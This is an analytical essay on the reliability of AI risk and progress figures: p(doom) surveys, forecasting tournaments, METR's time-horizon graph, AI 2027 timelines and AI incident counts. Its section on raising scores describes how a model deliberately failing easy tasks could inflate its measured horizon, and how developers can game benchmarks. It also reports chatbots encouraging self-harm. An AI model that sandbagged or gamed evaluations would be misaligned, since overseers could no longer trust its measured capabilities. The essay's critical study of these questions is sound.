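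Dietterich's objection about the assumption applies to the "extremely bad" question but not to the three extinction questions, which don't require it and had higher mean answers. The median was also higher when the question named a mechanism, as van Erven wanted. So these two faults, if they are faults, probably didn't inflate the result. His complaint that almost nobody who answers such a survey does a careful risk analysis is harder to answer, and Grace doesn't claim that respondents do one.

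Others objected to the funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has campaigned on AI risk. Grace replies that this kind of work is easy to fund, so her team has little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the money was spent on paying respondents, which was meant to reduce bias. Her reply answers the accusation of dishonesty better than the milder worry that funders influence which questions get asked. The team's release of the full questions and the anonymised answers helps with that worry, because anyone who dislikes the analysis can redo it.

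The most serious objection is that 85 percent of those invited didn't respond. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would overstate the field's concern. AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that this happened on a large scale. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk, and 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey. The best evidence is that the median was also 5 percent among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, since they were unlikely to have joined out of concern.

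That check can't detect sceptics like Dietterich, who read the questions and left. A small informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions. Suppose they all would have answered zero, and the other non-respondents would have answered as respondents did. These sceptics would make up 8.5 percent of everyone contacted. The median for the whole group would then be at about the 45th percentile of the answers received, which AI Impacts reports is still 5 percent. The share giving 10 percent or more to loss of control would fall from 51 to 47 percent. So the median is fairly robust against this kind of bias, but a few absent sceptics would be enough to make the claim about "half of AI researchers" false.

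A worse sample shows how large the effect of self-selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the first extinction question to people at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent band, and the mean was 50.5 percent. Anyone who quoted that as the view of "people who follow AI" would give a figure about ten times the median for AI researchers, mainly because of who chose to attend.

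### The 2022 tournament

In the 2022 exercise mentioned earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on one-off answers. Over several months, it brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting political and economic events, and paid them to persuade each other. Because it could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, it rewarded participants on long-range questions for predicting what the others would forecast. The organisers' theory is that people who work hard at such a question will converge on the truth, so a participant's best guess about the others' forecasts is their own careful estimate.

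The groups' median estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 stayed far apart. Grace and colleagues list them with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Group | Median | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| 15 general existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

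The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', but both intervals are wide and overlap between 0.49 and 0.75 percent, so the gap between these two groups is uncertain. The gap between superforecasters and general existential-risk experts is clearer, although it depends on the opinions of 15 people.

These intervals measure only how much the median might have changed with a different sample of participants, and individual estimates varied much more. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor note in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 percent or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates too close to zero to see on the report's graph.

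The months of debate barely narrowed the gap, and the institute's report concluded that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think participants kept their opinions because there was little evidence that could have changed them. The participants' written reasons fit this explanation, since they were mostly informal speculation about how AI might or might not kill people, with no quantitative model.

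They also worry that the published medians, 0.38 and 3 percent, are now an obvious reference point for the next tournament. Forecasters rewarded for matching other people's forecasts could do well by staying near one of them without thinking about AI at all. This mild form of gaming would look like growing agreement.

The superforecasters gave the lowest median in the table, so any bias towards high estimates among forecasters hasn't had much effect on the best of them. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect such a bias because the forecasting community overlaps with people who worry about existential risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that on Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, the average forecast for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 percent in March 2026. About 3 points of that came from AI, which matches the AI experts' median.

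### When the answer format changes

The institute also found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI depended heavily on the question's format, which should worry anyone who publishes such numbers. It tested two formats. In one, respondents first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than in the other format. For scale, 5 percent divided by a million is 1 in 20 million.

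Neither format shows what people really think. An empty percentage box encourages whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1 percent, already a very large chance of extinction. Using a lightning strike as an example pushes answers lower by suggesting that extinction from AI belongs with rare accidents, which is the point in dispute. The test also changed both the examples and the way people answered, so it can't show how much each contributed.

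AI Impacts doubts that the same effect distorts its own results. Grace argues that a researcher who believed the chance was one in a million would type 0% or 1%, and that it's hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. She adds that she knows of only one case where the effect has turned up, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. If examples of rare events corrected a simple mistake, people who had thought longer should have come across some and lowered their estimates.

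These are good reasons to think that the researchers' 5 percent isn't a clumsy way of writing one in a million. But they depend on respondents already having a fixed belief and only struggling to write it down. Many people probably first work out an estimate when they read the question, so its format helps determine what they believe.

Question format has affected AI researchers' answers on other questions. In the 2023 survey, half the respondents named the year in which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 percent chance of being feasible, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, and their combined answers put the 50 percent point 34 years away. The survey's four questions on extreme outcomes gave similar medians, which Grace takes as a sign of robustness. But all four asked for a percentage, so they don't show whether researchers'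 answers would shift with the change in format that moved the public's answers so much.

### What track records show

None of these groups can have a track record on extinction, but several have one on AI progress. In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it", Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In one of the smaller misses, superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count it was $100 billion in July. One of Todd's own misses was much larger. He predicted that models would score 32 percent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 percent by September. The Forecasting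 Research Institute's reviews of its own tournament also found that superforecasters and experts had mostly underestimated AI progress in their short-range forecasts.

This counts against Shendruk's claim that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's, at least about AI progress. To support the claim, she selectively quotes Grace and colleagues' candid admission that there are signs their respondents "are not accurate forecasters". She leaves out their remark, two sentences later, that an average of many noisy predictions can still be fairly accurate.

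Expecting AI to progress too slowly is a different mistake from underestimating how dangerous it would be. The probability of extinction from AI by 2100 is roughly the probability that AI capable of causing it arrives by then, multiplied by the probability that such AI does cause it. The scored forecasts are mostly evidence about the first probability. Suppose a superforecaster at the median of 0.38 percent gave such AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2100. That implies a 0.76 percent chance of extinction if it arrives. Even if the forecaster became certain of its arrival, the overall estimate would rise only to 0.76 percent, about a quarter of the AI experts' 3 percent. Correcting the arrival estimate alone would close the gap only if the forecaster had put the chance of arrival at about 13 percent or less (0.38 divided by 3).

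The two probabilities aren't fully independent, because AI that arrives sooner leaves less time to learn how to control it. A superforecaster who underestimated the speed of AI progress therefore has some reason to raise their probability of extinction too. How much to raise it depends on how hard AI is to control, which revenue figures and mathematics scores don't measure.

A good forecasting record wouldn't identify the right extinction estimate, even if the questions were closer to the subject, because calibration on everyday events is very weak evidence of calibration on rare ones. Narayanan and Kapoor show this with two imaginary forecasters. F knows the true probability of every event. G does too, but never forecasts below 1 percent, and so overstates the chance of one-in-a-million disasters by a factor of 10,000. If the two answer different sets of questions, F would need on the order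 of a trillion forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of a better Brier score (the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes), so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could ever detect G's error.

That is a little too strong, since the number falls to roughly 100,000 if F and G answer the same questions and most of the luck cancels out. But 100,000 shared questions is far more than any tournament could ask. We would also learn only about rare events in general, whereas the dispute is over whether extinction from AI is a rare event.

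The AI experts forecast the pace of AI more accurately than the superforecasters and also gave higher estimates of extinction. This is a weak reason to lean towards the experts' 3 percent. The company leaders in Todd's review erred only slightly about the pace, and in the other direction, yet the leaders' estimates of catastrophe listed by Shendruk range from Altman's "more than 0%" to Musk's 10 to 30 percent.

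## METR's time-horizon graph

Todd scored forecasts against results that anyone could look up. The best-known record of such results is a graph from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. It plots leading AI models' time horizons against their release dates. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The points climb exponentially. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly posting screenshots of the graph, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the graph also helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from Senator Sanders and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio.

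METR measures something that has already happened, so its numbers have a much firmer basis than a p(doom), and it publishes a confidence interval with each one. But Thomas Kwa, a main author of the paper that introduced the method, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

### How METR gets the number

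METR keeps a collection of tasks, most of them in software engineering, that range from looking up a fact to training a classifier. Each task has written instructions and a program that marks the result as a pass or fail. METR times skilled professionals on the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. This gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For example, times of two and eight hours give a length of four hours rather than five. If nobody tried the task, or nobody finished it, a researcher estimates its length.

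METR then sets each AI model the same tasks, typically eight times each, and lets it work without help. To summarise the results it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100 percent success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. The model's chance of completing a task of length *t* is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b)

and the fitting procedure looks for the values of *T* and *b* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When *t* equals *T*, the chance is one half, so *T* is the time horizon. The other number, *b*, sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

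The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. The 80 percent horizon is *T* × (1/4)^(1/*b*). Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had the longest horizon of any model in March 2026. Its 50 percent horizon was 12 hours and its 80 percent horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, so *b* is about 0.6, a gentle slope. On that curve, the model has a 66 percent chance of completing a four-hour task and a 40 percent chance of completing a 24-hour one.

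METR calculates the confidence interval by bootstrapping. It draws a random sample from its own tasks and attempts, with some appearing twice and others not at all, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. For Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, METR reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had "no idea" whether the true figure was three and a half hours or six and a half. The estimate was this uncertain mainly because METR had only 14 tasks that take people eight hours or more, so the upper end of the interval depended on a few results.

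### What readers get wrong, and what the slope supports

The hours in METR's time horizon are the time a task takes a person. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person five hours. Many people misread the horizon as the time a model can work alone, but a model usually finishes the tasks it can do much faster than a person would.

People also misunderstand "half the time" and assume they can hand over any task shorter than the horizon. Kwa notes that some work needs at least 98 percent reliability before automating it makes sense. For Opus 4.6, the formula puts the 98 percent horizon at about one minute. That figure is unreliable, since METR would need about 300 varied tasks in every length band to measure a 99 percent horizon, and it has fewer than that in total. But it does show that a 12-hour horizon is a poor guide to what work can be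 delegated.

Readers also apply the graph to every kind of job. When METR used its method in other fields, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models had poor vision. At that ratio, a model with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in software would have a horizon of about three to seven minutes in visual computer use. Even within software, METR's tasks have clearer goals than most real work and don't require knowledge of an existing codebase.

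The graph gives much better evidence about the rate of improvement than about any one model. If METR had overstated every horizon by a factor of two, the line would be one doubling too high, but its slope would be the same. Kwa says it doesn't matter whether GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds, because horizons have since grown by a factor of thousands. For the same reason, he sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best. He stood by the paper's long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months, and by its extrapolation to tasks of one working month (167 hours) in 2030.

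### METR's revisions

METR revised its collection of tasks soon after Kwa's note. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. The interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed considerably, to between 2 hours 50 minutes and about 12 hours. Its horizon rose by 11 percent and GPT-5's by 55 percent, while the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent.

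The revision lowered the early points and raised the later ones, which made the line steeper. METR reported in its announcement that the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days because METR had not retested the oldest models. Depending on the start date, anyone could now quote the revision as "no change" or as "a fifth faster". *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, summarized the growth as "10x per year". This was the post's figure, not METR's, but it was a reasonable compromise between the trend since 2023, which is about 7x per year, and the trend since 2024, which is about 17x.

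In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had included a penalty on steep curves. Such penalties are a common way to avoid fitting noise, but this one had little justification and made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses the 50 percent line at a longer task length, so the newest models' horizons were too high. Removing the penalty cut them by up to 20 percent. In a research note on the mistake, METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. Most of them lowered the recent 50 percent horizons further, by up to 35 percent, but the results generally stayed inside the published intervals.

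METR handled this error well. It explained the formula, gave the size of the change and looked for other faults before anyone asked. The wide interval also helped, because a 20 percent correction is small for a number that might be off by a factor of two. If METR had published only "12 hours", the same correction would have looked like a retraction.

The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working month in under ten months, around September 2027, more than two years ahead of the extrapolation Kwa had endorsed in January. So the slope is the graph's best-supported number, but it only describes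 past progress well, and it can change, as it already has.

METR also added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

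### Did the coverage improve?

In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the whole technology world as hanging on one graph, whose latest results had turned the mood "from feverish to panicked". It said the graph showed AI getting "twice as good" about every seven months. This distorts the graph, which shows the length of tasks doubling. Kwa had warned a month earlier that doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work a model can take over. In April, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) suggested that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

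The November stories were more balanced. Newsroom America's headline gives both the gains on checkable tasks and the lag on judgement. Faisal (2026) also pairs "AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work" with "but It Still Fails the Judgment Test" in its headline. METR probably helped by putting the difficulty of measurement in its own title and giving reporters a second result to write about. But a few stories can't show a general change.

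The old errors also persisted. Faisal's headline and opening leave out the 50 percent success rate, so "can now finish" sounds like "reliably finishes". The "week" comes from an article in The Information about GPT-6 Astra, while METR's top figure of 27 hours is about three and a half working days. Both November stories say the original graph showed a doubling every four months, but it showed a doubling every seven. This mistake hides the speed-up, because a reader who thinks the doubling time went from 4 months to 3.6 will conclude that hardly anything changed.

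METR could reduce the first of these errors by always giving two horizons in the same sentence, as in "12 hours at 50 percent success, about 1 hour at 80 percent". A journalist can still drop one, but will at least have to notice it. However, the 80 percent figure is less reliable. Kwa calls it something of an afterthought, and the choice of curve can double it.

### Objections to the measurement

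METR publishes its code and raw data alongside *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, so critics have been able to redo the analysis.

One weakness is that METR often doesn't know how long its tasks take people. Nguyen and Fithian count 29 percent of tasks without a valid measured time. Of the 31 long tasks that decide the newest horizons, METR had timed people on only 5. Its researchers' guesses are rough, and METR estimates that four in five fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks are probably shorter than METR thinks, because some are at the top of the list partly because somebody guessed too high. By METR's rough calculation, allowing for this would lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40 percent.

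Another fault has the opposite effect, lowering the horizons. METR ignores the time of people who tried a task and failed. If someone gives up after five hours, the task may well take more than five hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting these failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Kwa responds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons, in which case the failures are weak evidence of a task's length. The two corrections are similar in size, and it would be unwise to apply only the one that suits an argument.

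The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, whereas individual horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction when the human times were consistently off by as much as people usually differ. This supports Kwa's view that the slope of the trend matters more than the individual points.

An error that grows with the length of the task could still distort the slope. Suppose the best horizon appears to go from 30 minutes to 8 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings at four months each. If METR estimated the short tasks correctly but thought the long ones took twice as long as they do, the real rise was from 30 minutes to 4 hours, which is three doublings at more than five months each. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, raised this possibility about the acceleration in 2025, because most of the long tasks have no measured times.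 Kwa replies that such an error can't much affect the trend since 2019, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. He is right about the long trend, but most headlines are about the recent acceleration, which depends on the long tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, question METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. When they let the data from 26 models determine the relationship instead, they got better predictions of results that they had held back. Difficulty rises steadily with human time at most lengths, but hardly rises at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

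They don't dispute the exponential growth. But GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so a trend line that starts with GPT-4 in 2023 includes the easy stretch and probably makes progress in those years look faster than it was. The easy stretch can't explain the recent speed, because the newest models are far beyond 30 minutes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, also found a clear acceleration across several measures of capability, seemingly from the arrival of "reasoning" models in 2024. It adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

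Some of the agreement between METR's results is also weaker evidence than it looks. The original and revised collections share 155 tasks, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that they are therefore not independent replications. Most of the revised results fell inside the original intervals, partly because many of the tasks were the same.

The harshest critic, Naam (2026), accepts most of METR's work but attacks how people use it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about AI in their own staff's work. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He thinks this shows that the graph badly misleads people about what AI can do now.

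Naam's gap is too big to dismiss, and it fits what Kwa had said about messy work, but its size depends on the comparison. Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's general capability index into METR horizons instead of using horizons that METR had measured. He also mentions the objection that some of the tasks in company records are impossible, which could greatly affect an 80 percent horizon. If one task in four at every length is impossible, because the request makes no sense or a permission is missing, even a perfect model succeeds only 75 percent of the time, so its 80 percent horizon is zero. The office figures and METR's figures therefore probably measure different things, and an employer deciding how many people to replace should prefer the office figures.

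### How a company could raise its score

A program must be able to score METR's tasks, and tasks that a program can score also make good training material. A developer can give its model thousands of similar tasks and reinforce whatever passes. The model then improves most at self-contained problems with checkable answers, which are also the kind METR uses. Kwa says that to avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the laboratories build for training, "which is hard".

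This kind of training is gaming if a company does it to move the graph. Companies will usually have a better reason, which is that it also makes a model more useful to programmers. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason a company had. In either case, the measured time horizon rises faster than the model's ability to do ordinary work.

METR's first defence against models being trained on its tasks is to keep about 85 percent of them private. To test whether the public tasks had helped any model, it recalculated every time horizon without them. Most changed by 5 to 10 percent, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40 percent, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from five public tasks on AI research, where the model had improved sharply. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised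 them. METR thinks the model is just good at that kind of problem. That seems likely, but it also means that five tasks can change a horizon on this widely shared graph by nearly five hours.

Keeping the tasks secret doesn't stop developers from training on tasks of the same type. Tasks that people have to mark, like the judgement tasks METR added in November, help more, because a developer can't cheaply generate millions of marked attempts. But they also cost METR more, and the marks depend on who gives them.

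Failing easy tasks can also lengthen a model's time horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on easy tasks, so a few careless failures flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. In principle, a company could lengthen its model's horizon by having it fail some easy tasks. Nobody seems to have done this, and the effect was large only for Opus 4.6, but the possibility makes the horizon a poor basis for a legal threshold or a bonus.

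Developers also have the simpler option of choosing the set-up. In a test, a model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and tools. When METR changed its scaffold, GPT-4o's horizon on the same tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Most of the differences are within the error bars, but METR found that GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, o3, really did score better with the old scaffold.

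The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 is a starker example. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent on it, and ARC Prize, which makes the test, verified the run. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's statement, which adds that the run used a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, Astra scored 70.3 percent. Mowshowitz reports elsewhere that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard set-up, so whether Astra is ahead of Claude depends on which of Astra's scores is used.

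Both numbers are correct. The adapted run shows what the model can do with suitable tools, which is what someone worried about dangerous abilities needs to know. The standard run is better for comparing companies. ARC Prize published both, and anyone who repeats one without naming the set-up is citing selectively.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

Forecasters have extended METR's line into the future. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues describe, month by month, a scenario in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. They called it their best guess and said their goal was "predictive accuracy".

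In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note "to prevent misunderstandings". The year 2027 had been the mode, or single most likely year, in its writers' forecasts for artificial general intelligence. Their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. The median can fall later than the mode when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, each of the next four years 10 percent, and spreads the remaining 40 percent over the following decades. The mode is 2027 but the median is 2030. The title had room for only one year, and choosing the mode invited the misreading that the writers later had to correct. It also made the story much more memorable, and they may think that was worth the misunderstanding.

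After the story, the same group, the AI Futures Project, built a model that used METR's horizons to estimate when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. They call this point the Automated Coder. The result depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon takes as much effort as the one before. There is a good argument that doublings will eventually take less effort, because a machine that could do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon, and doublings that each took the same effort would never reach it.

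In a simplified calculation, the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months. If the milestone needs a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours, reaching it would take about 9.5 doublings.

| Each doubling takes | Time to the milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 23 months | October 2028 |
| the same time | 34 months | September 2029 |
| 10% more time than the last | 53 months | April 2031 |

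In the top row the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months, because the ever-shorter doublings add up to a finite time. The AI Futures Project applies the assumption to computing effort instead of calendar time, and its range is far wider. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), this one parameter can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR has little data that could settle the parameter's value, so the forecasters mostly have to choose it by judgement.

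Their published dates moved later, then earlier.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 2027 most likely year; medians later |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians: Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 |
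| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All expect it during 2027 |

The move from 2027 to late 2029 is smaller than it looks because it compares a mode with a median. The move in November 2026 switched to a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which replaces a company's researchers as well as its programmers, so that move is larger than it looks. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this milestone only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

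The reasons for the changes varied. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier after METR's revised tasks steepened the recent trend. By August the group was less confident in the graph. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses" because nobody knew which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would.

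They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and placed the Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The current uplift is uncertain. Kokotajlo's lower bound was 1.04, and a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With the other assumptions unchanged, 1.04 gives spring 2030 and 4 gives September 2027. These dates span less than three years, compared with two decades under the old method, so the new method is an improvement, although it relies on employees' impressions of their own speed.

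In November the forecast dates moved sharply earlier again, mainly because of METR's study of AI research speed at Anthropic, from which the group inferred that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admit that less than three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 percent chance. They list possible faults in their model and say they couldn't determine which was responsible. Critics can fairly use this admission to ask why anyone should trust the model's next forecast. But progress was faster than the model had predicted, which is awkward for critics who thought its predictions were too fast.

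Earlier results had given sceptics some support. In August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted METR's scores for GPT-5, including an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. A reader replied that this was strong evidence against *AI 2027*, because the curve that went with it reached four hours by the end of the year. The reader was right about the curve, as the gap was nearly tenfold, far more than METR's error bars could explain, and even Opus 4.6 managed only about 1 hour 10 minutes in early 2026. But the forecast as a whole did better. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the measurable predictions with events and found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. An opponent can call that a failure, while a supporter can point out that six months of predicted progress took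 eight or nine, and that most other forecasters in Todd's review had expected too little progress.

The group seems to have expected critics to say that it only ever pushes its dates back. The subtitle of its April update was "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", and the title of its November update ended with "After All". Naam, writing eleven days later, was not reassured by the direction of the change. He argued that the gap between such forecasts and AI's performance in real offices was growing every month.

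The end of 2027 should show who was closer, whereas a p(doom) can't be checked this way. But the November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and its writers are urgently calling for a pause. If they get one, their forecast will go untested, but their opponents will still be able to say that the date passed without it coming true.

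## Counts and forecasts of AI incidents

AI has already harmed people in ways that researchers can count, including scams with faked videos and crashes of self-driving cars. A count seems a sounder basis for a warning than a guess about extinction. The best-known count comes from the AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor began building in 2018 so that AI companies could learn from each other's failures, as airlines do. The database held more than 1,600 entries by September 2026.

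### What goes into the count

An entry in the AI Incident Database begins with a public source, usually a news report. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to accept a specific event if the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true. An event covered by ten articles gets one entry, as can an event with hundreds of victims.

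Near misses count too, but only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power gets an entry, while one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't. This is a sensible way to keep the database manageable, but the count therefore leaves out most occasions when safeguards worked.

The number of entries depends on how much people use AI, how often a use causes harm, and what share of the harms journalists report and people then submit to the database. In this invented example, all three change every year.

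| Year | Uses of AI | Harms per million uses | Harms | Share that reaches the database | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 1.0 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 2 | 2 billion | 0.8 | 1,600 | 12.5% | 200 |
| 3 | 4 billion | 0.6 | 2,400 | 5% | 120 |

Between the first and second years, entries double, harms rise by 60 percent and harm per use falls by a fifth. A campaigner can truthfully say that recorded incidents doubled, and a company that its product became safer. In the third year reporters lose interest, so entries fall by 40 percent even though harms rise by half. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, warns of both kinds of error in the real database, because public attention adds entries just as AI use grows and routine failures may later attract less coverage.

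Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to separate these factors for a real harm. They looked at conversations in which Americans sought support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. Matching entries in the database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Using OpenAI's published figures and web traffic data, they estimated that such failures rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations in which Americans sought such support rose from 4 million to 12 million. So entries rose sixfold and failures by two-thirds, but the failure rate fell from about 60 percent to 33 percent.

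The totals are rough and may be much too high. OpenAI had measured its failure rates on especially challenging conversations, and the team applied them to every such conversation on every company's chatbot. The direction of change is more trustworthy, because the team used the same method for both years. But the team calculated only a 59 percent chance that use had risen while harm per use fell, and a 10 percent chance that both had risen. In the remaining cases, the trend was too weak to classify.

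The same exercise shows how a company's openness can make it look worse. The team also used a language model to estimate how many instances of harm the matching entries described. The estimate rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,000 and 110,000 in 2025. Two entries accounted for nearly all of the increase, and one of them was based on OpenAI's own statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. Google had published no such figure for its Gemini chatbot by May 2026, so Gemini added nothing comparable to the total.

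### How people use the counts

The yearly totals appear in many places with little or no adjustment. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) says that documented incidents "continued to rise", from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Globaia repeats the 362 and notes that the steep rise after 2022 coincides with the public release of large language models. The same period also brought far more AI users and far more journalists writing about AI. ChatGPT's weekly users nearly tripled during 2025, from about 300 million to 850 million, while the database's yearly total grew by 55 percent.

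Shendruk rejects p(doom) because it isn't based on measurements, but she puts a chart of the database's monthly counts under the heading "As AI spreads, harms overall are on the rise". She admits that the data are "very imprecise". Her heading is probably true, since it concerns total harm and AI use has grown so fast, but the chart can't establish it. She is more lenient with the counts than with the extinction estimates.

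*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) also opens with the rising totals, but Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the increase partly reflects greater media scrutiny. Booth then divides the entries by type, which is more informative. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of people using AI maliciously had grown eightfold since 2022. Press attention still affects these figures, but a general surge of interest in AI can't easily explain why some types fell as others rose.

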